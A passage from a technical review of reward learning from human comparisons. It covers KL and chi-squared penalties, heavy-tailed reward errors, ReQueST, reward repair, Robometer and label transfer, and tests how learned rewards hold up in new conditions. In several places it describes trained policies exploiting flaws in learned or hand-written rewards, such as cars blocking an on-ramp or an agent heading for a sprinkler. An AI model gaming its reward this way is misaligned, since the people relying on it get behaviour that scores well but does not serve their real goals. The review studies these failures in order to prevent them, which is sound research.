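The KL penalty is also a weak measure of coverage because it uses the logarithm of the ratios between the policy's probabilities and those in the reference data. If a policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up one step in 10,000 of the reference data, the KL divergence is 3.9 and χ² is about 2,500. If the situation is 100 times rarer, the KL divergence rises only to 6.2, while χ² rises to about 250,000. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, a limit on KL divergence narrows the set of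 policies for which coverage matters, but doesn't guarantee bounded ratios.

Whether this weakness does harm depends on how common large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can work well if the reward's errors have light tails, so that large errors are extremely rare. If the tails are heavy, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. Suppose the learned reward is too high by a million on one in 10¹² of the reference policy's decisions. A policy that triggers this error once in 1,000 decisions gains 1,000 in average learned reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.02. If the error were 28, the same shift would gain less than 0.03.

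Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, though they warn that future rewards may differ. Mapping the reward into a fixed range, as in T-REX's Atari experiments, rules out arbitrarily large errors.

In tasks with many steps, penalising changes in the choice of action can miss large changes in where the agent goes. For example, suppose the original policy steps left or right with equal probability for 1,000 steps. A new policy that steps right 60% of the time has a KL divergence from the original of 0.02 per step, but it takes the agent 200 cells to the right on average. The original policy would get that far right less than once in a billion runs.

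*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses χ² divergence to penalise a policy for shifting away from the states and actions of the starting policy. It proves that optimising a flawed reward with this penalty can still improve the true reward, if the two are suitably correlated under the starting policy. In all its test environments, penalising shifts in visited states led to better true performance than penalising changes in action choice. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also replaces the KL penalty with one based on χ², in a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. Its guarantee requires the comparison data to cover only one good policy.

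### Adding up the errors with a clipped penalty

In practice, a program estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers. A few answers with extreme probability ratios can make the estimate unstable, so engineers often *clip* the logarithm of each ratio to lie between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the combined effect of clipping, limited sampling and a shift away from the reward's training data. The bound applies to the gap between a policy's measured score, including the clipped penalty, and its true score with the exact penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

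$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} \;+\; C\sqrt{L} \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\ell-\ell^{\tau}\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of prompts used to measure the score, K the number of answers per prompt, L the reward's mean squared error on its training distribution, ℓ the log ratio for an answer and ℓ^τ its clipped value. The first term is sampling error. The second is the coverage bound, where C is the root coverage term. The third is the average amount that clipping removes from the penalty.

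With 1,000 prompts, four answers each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.14 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Using 100 times as many prompts reduces it to 0.014. If the reward's root mean squared error is 0.05 and C is 4, the shift term is 0.2, and more prompts don't reduce it. To reduce it, an engineer would need a more accurate reward or comparisons closer to what the policy now writes.

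Clipping at a lower τ reduces the sampling term but removes more of the penalty. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing τ, which in this example would clip roughly the most extreme 14% of ratios.

The shift term requires rewards between 0 and 1, a finite χ², a log ratio whose average size is finite, and a policy that gives no probability to prompts and answers outside the reward's training distribution. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually can't observe L from comparisons, so the formula is more useful for understanding where errors come from than for certifying a particular system. It applies to a policy chosen before the measurement. A second version covers policies chosen afterwards but has a larger sampling term. Both versions show only that the policy's measured score is close to its true score, not that the policy is good.

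### What caution costs

Both methods may miss the best behaviour if it lies outside the data. Suppose comparisons show that a known route is worth about 5, but nobody has compared a shortcut that is actually worth 9. If the data allow the shortcut to be worth anything from −10 to 10, a pessimistic planner rates it at −10 and takes the known route, losing about 4. If the shortcut had been worth −10, the same caution would have saved about 15.

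New comparisons that include the shortcut would narrow its range, and the planner could then take it. But a KL penalty of fixed strength still discourages an unusual action after thousands of comparisons have established that the action is good, and it rules out any action the reference policy never takes.

The two methods also respond differently to new dynamics. In the blocked corridor, suppose the old policy turned left 99% of the time but labellers had compared trips down both corridors. A KL penalty towards the old policy subtracts 4.6β from the agent's objective for always turning right, which is now the only way to the goal. A pessimistic planner whose model includes the barrier has good estimates for the right-hand corridor and poor ones for pushing at the barrier, so it turns right. This advantage depends on a reliable measure of uncertainty. The learned penalty that Tien and colleagues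 tried in their robot tasks made the policies worse.

A KL penalty makes some guarantees easier to obtain because it changes the target policy. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), the data have to cover the policy that is best after subtracting the penalty, and that policy depends on the penalty's strength. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that data from the reference policy can be enough to learn this target without a separate coverage assumption. Both papers study recorded rewards, not comparisons. The target can be far from the best behaviour, as in the table above, where the policy with β = 2 almost never takes an action worth 10.

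### Where the data have no coverage

If the policy reaches a state–action pair that never appears in the data, the ratio d/μ is infinite and the coverage bound doesn't limit the error. No proof can give a finite bound without further assumptions, because the comparisons fit opposite rewards for that pair equally well, as with Hopper lying on its back.

Knowing the range of the reward limits the error only weakly. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, the error in an unseen situation is at most 20. If a policy spends 2% of its steps in such situations, they add at most 0.4 to the average error per step, but if it spends all its steps there, the average error could reach 20. More comparisons of familiar behaviour don't lower these limits. Shared features can give a tighter limit, as they did for action D, but only if the reward is the same weighted sum of those features in the new situations.

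Pessimism has the same limitation, because it guarantees only that the learned policy will do nearly as well as the best policy the data cover. Suppose two legs of the four-legged ant robot stop working, and the comparisons show only normal running and standing. Every way of moving forward now involves crawling postures that nobody has compared, so the best covered policy may be to stand still. A pessimistic policy that also stands still would then meet the guarantee.

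## Whether choosing the right comparisons makes the reward hold in new conditions

A cautious policy avoids behaviour that nobody has compared, but another option is to collect comparisons of that behaviour. In the usual training loop, labellers see only what the current policy does, so their answers cover crawling only if the ant has already crawled. Several researchers therefore attribute much of the trouble with learned rewards to which trajectories labellers are asked to compare, and have built methods that choose them deliberately.

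### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed ReQueST, which invents clips for the user to judge. It starts with recordings of random behaviour and fits a model that predicts what each action leads to. It then searches for the clip τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

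J measures how useful an answer about the clip would be, p is the clip's probability under the model, and λ sets how realistic the clip has to be. In each round the program makes one clip for each of four versions of J:

- **Uncertain.** Four reward networks, trained from different random starting weights, disagree most about this clip.
- **High reward.** The current reward rates this clip highest. If the reward contains a mistake that a policy would exploit, this search may find it before any policy does.
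- **Low reward.** The current reward rates this clip lowest. Such clips add examples of dangerous behaviour, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.
- **Novel.** This clip is as different as possible from those already labelled, whatever its reward. It helps early on, when disagreement between the networks is a poor guide to what they don't know.

The user labels the steps of each clip, the program refits the networks, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a planner uses the learned reward and a model of the dynamics.

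In one experiment, an agent on a square map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two ways of collecting clips from the training environment. One ran a planner that maximised the current reward, much like the method of Christiano and colleagues, and the other acted at random. Both rarely went near the trap, and the resulting rewards identified none of the unsafe states. During testing, these agents never succeeded and ended up in the trap 75% of the time. The reward from ReQueST identified all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

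The high-reward clips also corrected a mistake similar to the one in the Feeding task, where the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, so the reward network also rated positions beyond the goal highly. The first high-reward clips were therefore in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, and the false peak in the reward disappeared.

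Reddy and colleagues ran two other tests. In one, a classifier learned from handwritten digits 5 to 9 and then had to recognise 0 to 4. The other used Car Racing, a top-down video game. They report at least twice the final performance of the baselines. But the Car Racing result isn't evidence of transfer, because the starting conditions were the same in training and testing.

ReQueST had a lot of help in the other two tests. The model that generated digits was trained on all ten, including the five reserved for the test. On the map, Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0 and wrote the dynamics by hand, so a clip could jump from the starting corner straight into the trap. When they drew clips at random from the same models, ignoring all four goals, learning was slower on the digits and the map, and clearly worse in Car Racing. In the two tests with changed starting conditions, much of the benefit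 probably came simply from being able to show the new states.

None of the four goals was best in every task. Leaving out the uncertain clips hurt results on the digits and the map, while the low-reward clips mattered most in Car Racing. Choosing novel clips helped with the digits at first but later wasted questions on near-duplicates.

### What category labels leave open

The users in these tests were programs that labelled each step "good", "unsafe" or "neutral" instead of comparing clips. Reddy and colleagues had fixed the reward for each category in advance. On the map, a good step earned 1, an unsafe step −10 and a neutral step 0.

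Category labels make the task easier in two ways. They mark the exact step at which something went wrong, whereas a comparison gives one answer for a whole clip. They also give the size of the reward, which is hard to recover from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller comparing a step on empty floor with a step in the trap prefers the floor 99.995% of the time if the trap's reward is −10, and 99.3% of the time if it is −5. It would take hundreds of answers to tell these apart, and the difference may matter when a planner evaluates a shortcut along the edge of the trap. Reddy and colleagues suggest that comparisons could replace the labels in principle, but they did not test this.

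Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. A contractor drew a curve over each generated clip to show how good every moment was, instead of choosing categories. This took 10 hours, and recording enough exploration to build the model took another 20 contractors 160 hours.

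The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were the contractors' mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues repeated the process without the recordings that contained a fall, and the agent was about as safe as before. A person who can see that the edge is close can mark it as bad without seeing a fall. A hand-written rule also added 100 points whenever the agent seemed to have eaten an apple, so the reward was not entirely learned.

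### Choosing comparisons for the place of use

Most methods for choosing comparisons look for the answer that would tell them most about the reward's parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this wastes questions, because many parameters make no difference where the reward will be used. Their method looks for the comparison after which the remaining plausible rewards would agree most about behaviour in the target setting. It gives every possible pair of clips a score and asks about the pair that scores highest:

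$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{\operatorname{avg}_{r,r'}\; f(r,r')\,P(i \mid r)\,P(i \mid r')}{\operatorname{avg}_{r}\; P(i \mid r)}$$

P(i | r) is the probability that someone with reward r picks clip i of the pair. The averages are taken over rewards r and r′ drawn independently from those still plausible, and f measures how well two rewards agree in the target setting.

For example, suppose a person either likes or dislikes speed and either likes or dislikes noise, with all four combinations equally likely. One comparison would reveal the person's preference about speed, and another their preference about noise. Each rules out half the combinations, so the usual method favours neither. But if every machine in the target setting is equally quiet, only speed affects the ranking there. Let f be 1 when two rewards rank the target behaviour the same way and 0 otherwise. The formula gives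 the speed comparison a score of 1 and the noise comparison a score of 0.5, so the program selects the speed comparison.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The comparisons showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was meant for a Jaco arm. The method had to learn where the spoon should be held, and the true reward was higher the closer the spoon came to that point. A program answered the comparison questions, agreeing with the true reward about 95% of the time. With three choices of f, the method learned a reward that matched the true one on the Jaco arm better than the usual method's reward did.

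Two other tests gave the same result. One used artificial data with 15 features. The other involved learning simulated tastes in writing from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and applying them to a philosophy forum. The largest reported improvement is 85%.

These are gains in efficiency. In the feeding task, the learner was given the form of the reward, which depended only on distance to a single point. Once the learner finds that point, the reward is right for any arm, so ordinary questions should also find it, given enough of them. Ellis and colleagues also measured agreement between rewards without training a policy on them, which can miss errors that a policy would exploit. Their calculations require sampling many plausible rewards, and the researchers leave neural networks with many parameters to future work.

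### Repairing a hand-written reward

An engineer can often write a reward formula that is right about most behaviour but badly wrong about a little of it. In one traffic simulation, the formula rewards the average speed of all vehicles. The self-driving cars trained on it block a motorway's on-ramp, which keeps the traffic already on the motorway moving fast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair to find and correct such mistakes. With this method, new policies did well on a frozen reward.

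Each round compares the newest policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, so training itself finds whatever the formula overrates. The correction g, which the method adds to the formula, minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{right}}\left[g(\tau^1)^2 + g(\tau^2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{wrong}}\left[g(\tau^{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

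Here g(τ) is the total correction to the reward over a trajectory. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward. The second penalises any correction to pairs that the original formula ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the formula ranks wrongly, and penalises corrections to the reward of the trajectory the labeller preferred.

Suppose the formula gives a reward of 10 to a trajectory that blocks the ramp and 6 to one that merges normally, and the labeller prefers merging. To put merging ahead by 2, the correction could add 6 to merging's reward or subtract 6 from blocking's. The ordinary loss is the same either way, but the last part adds 36λ₂ if the correction raises merging's reward and nothing if it lowers blocking's. This penalty matters because the reference policy may be mediocre, and raising the reward for everything it does would teach the new policy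 to copy it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. Within the number of comparisons they allowed, it matched or beat every other method in all four tasks, including learning a reward from scratch. It also beat its reference policy each time. The results are averages over three runs.

The number of comparisons was still large. One round used 361 in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. A program supplied the labels, but at seven seconds per answer, a person would need about 12 hours to label one round of the pandemic task.

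The tomato task shows how badly chosen comparisons can keep an agent from exploring. A sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the formula rewards the agent for going there. A similar repair method compared only trajectories from the current policy. In all of them the agent headed for the sprinkler, and in the better ones it watered a few tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those few squares, so the next policy led the agent back to them, and it never explored the rest of the grid.

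Choosing good comparisons was not enough by itself, however. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept their pairs but replaced their loss with the ordinary one, the policies did worse and became less stable in all four tasks. When they used their loss with the other repair methods, which chose pairs differently, those methods matched theirs only in the traffic task. Replacing the reference policy with an untrained one made little difference, so the reference seems to be useful mainly because it visits other states, and much less because of its skill.

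This may help explain why new comparisons failed to repair the rewards in the preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues, who kept training the same network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained the correction from scratch in every round on all the comparisons collected so far, which made early mistakes less likely to persist.

They also prove two guarantees. If a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the total loss over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This proof needs a version of the method that sometimes compares two other policies, chosen because their features differ in the most uncertain way, but the experiments never made these comparisons.

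The other guarantee is that, with unlimited comparisons, the final policy will be at least as good as the reference policy. It assumes that labellers judge by regret and never make mistakes, but the simulated labeller judged by return and sometimes made them. The guarantee is also very weak when the reference policy is untrained.

Neither proof covers a change in the dynamics, and the experiments did not test one. The correction might not be sensible in the new conditions, even if the formula still is. Both penalties apply only to compared trajectories, so on other trajectories g is as unconstrained as any other learned reward.

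### Comparisons with reasons

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person create the behaviour to be compared. They recorded 600 episodes of Car Racing and fitted a world model to them. The person then drove inside the model for about five minutes, occasionally leaving the road on purpose. The program cut these drives into 20-step clips and paired them at random. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better.

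The answers about safety change the strength of the label. A preference between two safe clips is labeled 0.75 instead of 1, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.75. That probability corresponds to a difference of log 3, or about 1.1, between the clips' total rewards. When only one clip is safe, the label is 1, and widening the difference always lowers the loss. The labels therefore provide some of the information about the size of reward differences that plain comparisons lack.

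Kazantzidis and colleagues prove only that the safety comparisons affect training more strongly while the network's predictions are still uncertain, which is weaker than their claim that the resulting reward puts safety first.

With 500 comparisons that included reasons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain comparisons. But it scored lower than with the better of two plain versions, because it slowed down for bends. Each version drove ten test episodes. Giving reasons added less than a second to the average answer time.

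They also ran ReQueST with a real user. Its search took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip, so the best reward required about four hours of waiting. With category labels, clips from the user's own driving led to higher scores than ReQueST's clips, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Switching from category labels to comparisons raised the scores again for the same amount of the user's time. Comparisons can therefore work well on invented clips, at least in a driving game.

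The answers about pairs with an unsafe clip have to be right. When Kazantzidis and colleagues reversed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car drove only a little worse, but its driving collapsed when they corrupted 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip. Two labellers disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, excluding pairs that either labeller skipped.

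### Grey roads and green grass

Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the track after training the car, though they describe most of the results without figures. The car could still drive the circuit in the opposite direction, and a wider road made little difference. The car trained on plain comparisons could not stay on a narrower road, while the one trained with reasons tried to stay on even when it barely fitted. Making the car larger, which also changed its dynamics, lowered performance slightly.

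Changing the colour of either the road or the grass also did little harm, but performance dropped sharply when both changed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward network had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. One familiar colour was enough to guide the car, but without either, the reward could no longer rank the planner's options reliably.

The person had said which clips were unsafe, but not which part of the image made them so, and the grass was green in every clip. The test doesn't prove that the reward was at fault, because the planner also relied on a model trained only on grey roads and green grass, and that model's predictions may also have failed. Scoring real images of the recoloured track with the learned reward would help separate the two explanations.

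Hwang and colleagues make more use of the reason's wording, which determines what the network may use to explain the choice. But their network still had to learn what a "larger" cube looks like from clips that showed larger cubes of both colours. If every road in a set of driving clips was grey, a network might still learn that a driver's reason such as "it stayed on the road" means "it stayed on the grey part".

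### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | What someone must supply beforehand | Change in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | A model that can produce the new states | Different starting position; different digits |
| Target-aware selection | Examples of behaviour from the new setting, and the general form of the reward | Different robot arm; different forum |
| Reward repair | A roughly correct formula, a reference policy, and an environment in which to retrain | New policies in the same environment |
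| Preferences with reasons | A model of the environment, and a person who thinks of the relevant mistakes | Road width, car size, direction and colours |

Target-aware selection requires the most specific knowledge of the new setting, because it needs existing trajectories from there. ReQueST doesn't need them if its model is broad enough, but a model fitted to recordings of dry roads lacks the data to simulate a skid on ice realistically. The person who drives inside the model is limited in the same way. Reward repair needs no forecast as long as the environment stays the same, since each new policy reveals the next mistake. If the environment changes, someone has to repeat the repair in the new one. In the grid worlds of Larian and colleagues, the teacher needed the true reward to choose environments and comparisons.

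Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest artificially changing the texture, lighting and colour of the original recordings. This would probably have prevented the failure with the recoloured track, but only if someone had thought to vary colour before training.

Preparing the reward for new conditions also uses up some of the available questions. When Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on the digits and the map without changing the starting conditions, it did no better than the ordinary ways of collecting clips, and sometimes did worse.

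## Robot rewards carried to new tasks, bodies and scenes

Choosing comparisons for a new setting requires some idea of what will change. Another approach is to start from a large network already trained on images of many objects, rooms and robots, so that the new setting differs less from its training data. The small reward networks of Tien and colleagues, which gave too much weight to joint speed or signed distance, were each trained on one task. A network trained on more varied data might rely less on correlations that happen to hold in one set of recordings.

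### A reward model for many robots

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, tested this idea with just over a million trajectories, at least three times as many as the earlier general-purpose robot reward models they list used. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, and called the resulting model Robometer. It takes an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and eight frames from a video of a robot. For each frame, it predicts whether the task is complete and how far it has progressed, from 0 to 1. The progress score serves as the reward. Given a second video, Robometer also predicts which of the two shows the better attempt.

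The training data cover 21 kinds of robot and include successful demonstrations, simulations, videos of people in kitchens and many failed attempts. In a successful demonstration, the progress label rises evenly with time, so a frame a quarter of the way through is labeled 0.25.

No person made the comparisons. A program built them from the recordings in three ways:

- It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one.
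- It pairs videos of two different tasks and gives the instruction for only one of them.
- It pairs a successful video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

### What comparisons add when failures have no score

If a robot drops a marker while carrying it to a pen holder, its progress should rise and then fall, but someone would have to decide by how much at each frame. Most recorded failures have no such labels, so a model that learns only from progress labels can't use them. A model that learns from comparisons can use this failure if another robot is known to have got the marker into the holder.

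A network trained only on successful demonstrations may learn the wrong cue. Progress in these demonstrations rises as the arm approaches the holder, so the network can fit the labels by following the arm and ignoring the marker. It would then give a high score to an arm that arrives without the marker. To predict which of the two attempts is better, the network has to use the marker. In an example from Liang and colleagues, Robometer's progress score fell sharply when the marker dropped, while the score from RoboReward, another 2026 reward model, stayed high.

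Comparisons also make recordings with unreliable endings usable. Operators often leave the camera running after the robot has finished, so labels based on elapsed time are wrong. For this reason, Liang and colleagues used one collection of 108,118 trajectories only for comparisons.

To measure how much the comparisons helped, the researchers also trained versions of the model without them. The table gives two measures for each version. *Ranking* is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts that the reward puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a value of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The *gap* is the average difference in final progress score between successes and failures at the same task.

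| Training | Ranking, new simulated tasks | Gap | Ranking, new real scenes | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failures | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the comparison loss. It helped even without recorded failures, because the program could still reverse videos and pair videos with the wrong instructions. The reversed videos seem to matter most. Without them, the full model's ranking in the new real scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the gap between its final scores for successes and failures halved. Even with them, that gap was only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

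Another common measure, the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, barely reflected the improvement. It was 0.93 with progress labels alone and 0.94 with the full method. A model that tracked only elapsed time would score perfectly on this test. Like held-out accuracy, the correlation can be high even when the reward has errors that matter to a policy.

The comparisons affect the reward only indirectly. One output uses both videos to predict which is better, while a separate output predicts progress using only the first video up to the current frame. The two outputs share most of the network, so training one changes the features available to the other, but nothing requires their predictions to agree.

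Liang and colleagues also tried the standard Bradley–Terry method, which scores each video separately, but its ranking score in new scenes was only 0.33, hardly better than with no comparisons. They suggest that a network can compare two videos better when it processes them together. Robometer is therefore good evidence that comparisons can improve a reward, but weaker evidence that the Bradley–Terry method can do so.

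### How much pretraining contributes

The new real-world scenes came from three universities. The test included several hundred videos, with unfamiliar camera positions and three bodies absent from Robometer's training data. Liang and colleagues ran other systems on the same videos, which helps separate the effect of general pretraining from the effect of training on robot rewards.

| System | General pretraining | Training on robot rewards | Ranking |
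|---|---|---|---:|
| TOPReward | Vision-language model | None | 0.13 |
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | Vision-language model | None | 0.19 |
| Smaller network | Image and text encoders only | Robometer's data | 0.01 |
| RoboReward-4B | Vision-language model | About 45,000 trajectories | 0.50 |
| Robometer's method | Vision-language model | RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer | Vision-language model | About a million trajectories | 0.64 |

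TOPReward, also from 2026, prompts an existing model to judge whether a video shows the task completed and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL prompts a model to estimate progress from shuffled frames. Neither ranked attempts well, so general knowledge of images and language was not enough. A network trained on robot data without a pretrained vision-language model did no better, but it had about 500 million parameters instead of four billion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

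A second test supports the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen model on 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections, but it scored only 0.10 on ranking. Robometer scored 0.44 without fine-tuning on those data and 0.80 with it. Broad pretraining seems to help a great deal, but mainly when followed by training on data from many robots, including many failed attempts.

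How well the model generalises also depends on the kind of mistake. Its comparison output was right 97.6% of the time when choosing between videos of different tasks, and 82.5% of the time when choosing between better and worse attempts at the same task. Recognising an unfamiliar robot's task is apparently easier than judging how well the robot does it.

Results also depend on the benchmark. GPT-5 mini ranked attempts poorly in the new scenes, but on RoboReward's own benchmark, which uses grades from 1 to 5, it had a smaller average error (0.69) than Robometer's method trained on RoboReward's data (0.75). Liang and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grades and to a protocol that uses only the final frame.

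### Policies trained with Robometer

All these results concern scores and rankings, but Liang and colleagues also used the frozen reward to train policies.

| Use of the reward | New to the reward model | Success with Robometer | Success with alternatives |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Practice on a real arm: move a bowl | Scene | 85% | RoboReward 55%; imitated policy 20% |
| Practice on a real arm: put corn in a pot, then add the lid | Scene | 70% | RoboReward 20%; imitated policy 20% |
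| Training from good and bad recordings, two tasks | Robot | 2.4 times the best alternative | RoboReward; a reward only for success |
| Choosing recordings for a policy to imitate, two tasks | Robot | 4.5 times the best alternative | Other ways of choosing |

The two practice experiments come closest to the comparison central to the dispute about transfer. They began with π0, a policy trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. In the cluttered test scene, the robot moved the bowl successfully in 20% of trials before practice and 85% after about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward. The reward had never been fitted to that scene. The model was also used to determine when the robot had finished, and people only had to reset the objects.

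In RoboReward, a reward that transferred less well often gave the maximum score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake.

This comparison of a reward with an imitated policy is still unfair, because only the reward-trained policy could practise in the new scene. A fairer test would also give the imitated policy 40 minutes of new demonstrations. The reward-trained policy also depended on π0, which turns random numbers into movements. It learned which numbers to supply, so it could choose only among movements that π0 could already produce. This probably made it harder for the policy to exploit mistakes in the reward. The Reacher policy that learned to spin its arm had no such restriction.

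Liang and colleagues removed that dependence in a smaller simulated experiment. They fitted a version of the reward to one set of tasks, then used it to train policies from random weights on two new tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. These policies learned two to four times as efficiently as policies rewarded only for success. They also learned faster than policies trained with versions of the reward that lacked comparisons or failures, so the better rankings did lead to better training. But the researchers chose tasks that an agent could eventually learn from the success reward alone, and they did not run a policy trained by imitation.

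In the test in the table's third row, the policy learned only from recordings. The test in the fourth row used no reinforcement learning, because the reward only selected recordings to copy. Both tests used robots that were not in Robometer's training data, but neither tested the reward with a policy that could search freely for high scores on a new body.

Because the model works from video, it can't detect mistakes involving contact forces or how securely a gripper holds an object until the consequences become visible. Its score can also stall during long tasks if the instruction is brief. For "make coffee", the score rose consistently only when Liang and colleagues spelled out the steps.

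### From one leg to two

Robometer learns about many bodies at once. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) tried a much simpler transfer, using people's comparisons of trajectories from the one-legged Hopper to train a two-legged walker. All the comparisons had already been collected for Hopper alone, whereas Ellis and colleagues had chosen their questions about one robot arm to suit another.

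The SARA method separates the compared clips into a preferred set and a rejected set, ignoring which clip was paired with which, rather than using the Bradley–Terry formula. A network learns to represent each set as a list of numbers, so that random groups of preferred clips get similar lists and groups of rejected clips get different ones. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the list for the agent's trajectory so far and the list for the whole preferred set. The reward is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

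Hopper has 11 state measurements and 3 motors, while the walker has 17 and 6. To make Hopper's data fit the walker's format, Rajaram and colleagues copied the angles, speeds and forces of Hopper's leg to create a second leg that moves identically. This is unrealistic, since a good walker alternates its legs. They trained the network on 500 of these altered comparisons, used it to score recorded walker trajectories, and trained a new walker policy on those recordings.

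Averaged over eight runs, the policy scored only a few points lower than one trained on comparisons of the walker itself, which scored 78.2 on a scale where 100 is about expert level. A policy trained on the true reward scored 77.5. Rajaram and colleagues did not include an imitated policy in the transfer test.

This surprising result may be due more to the recordings than to the reward, because a policy trained on recordings can do reasonably well even with a poor reward. In the same paper, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model had a correlation of −0.09 with the true reward on a different Hopper dataset, yet its policies averaged 89.6, against 80.8 for policies trained on the true reward, with wide variation in both. Showing that the walker learned from Hopper's comparisons would also require a control with an uninformative reward, such as the same number at every step.

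In a second experiment, Rajaram and colleagues let the policy practise. They assumed a person preferred a two-jointed arm to move anticlockwise, and chose preferred examples of reaching an easy target. They then added the learned reward to the known reward for reaching a harder target. The new policy took the longer anticlockwise route, whereas a policy trained on the task reward alone went clockwise. The preference therefore carried over to a new target, but the learned reward only had to influence the style of movement, because a correct task reward already specified the goal.

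### Moving the labels to a new task

An engineer can reuse the labels people gave instead of reusing a reward. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) matches clips from an old task, where every pair has a label, with unlabelled clips from a new task, then copies the labels across.

Clips from different tasks are hard to compare directly, because an open drawer and a pressed button have little in common. Their method, which uses a technique called *optimal transport*, therefore compares distances within each task. If two clips are very different in the old task, their matches in the new task should be about equally different. It searches for the matching T that minimises

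$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left| d_{\text{old}}(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_{\text{new}}(y_j,y_{j'}) \right|^2 T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

Here x and y are clips from the old and new tasks, d is the distance between two clips in the same task, and T_ij measures how strongly old clip i matches new clip j.

For example, suppose people preferred old clip 1 to old clip 2. New clip A matches clip 1 with a weight of 0.8 and clip 2 with 0.2, and new clip B matches clip 1 with 0.2 and clip 2 with 0.8. The evidence for preferring A is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the evidence for preferring B is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the program labels A as better.

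The distances don't measure how good a behaviour is. If the good clips and the bad clips formed two groups of exactly the same shape, matching one task's good clips to the other's bad clips would fit as well as the correct match, but would reverse every label that compares a good clip with a bad one. The method relies on good and bad behaviour having different patterns of variation, and on those patterns being similar in both tasks.

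Liu and colleagues tested ten pairs of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window. On average, 74.9% of the labels transferred from the first task to the second were correct, ranging from 63.2% to 87.0%. They fitted a new reward to these labels and trained a new policy on recordings of the second task. The policies succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% when a program labelled the second task using its true reward. Success rose to 78.1% when the reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, which made it less sensitive to wrong labels.

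These policies did well considering that a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, a much smaller share of wrong labels was enough to make a policy much worse, possibly again because the policies of Liu and colleagues learned only from recordings. In an object-lifting task, labels that were 63.2% correct led to a success rate of 74.4%, while correct labels led to 68.8%. The runs varied a lot, but label accuracy clearly wasn't the main limit on performance in this task.

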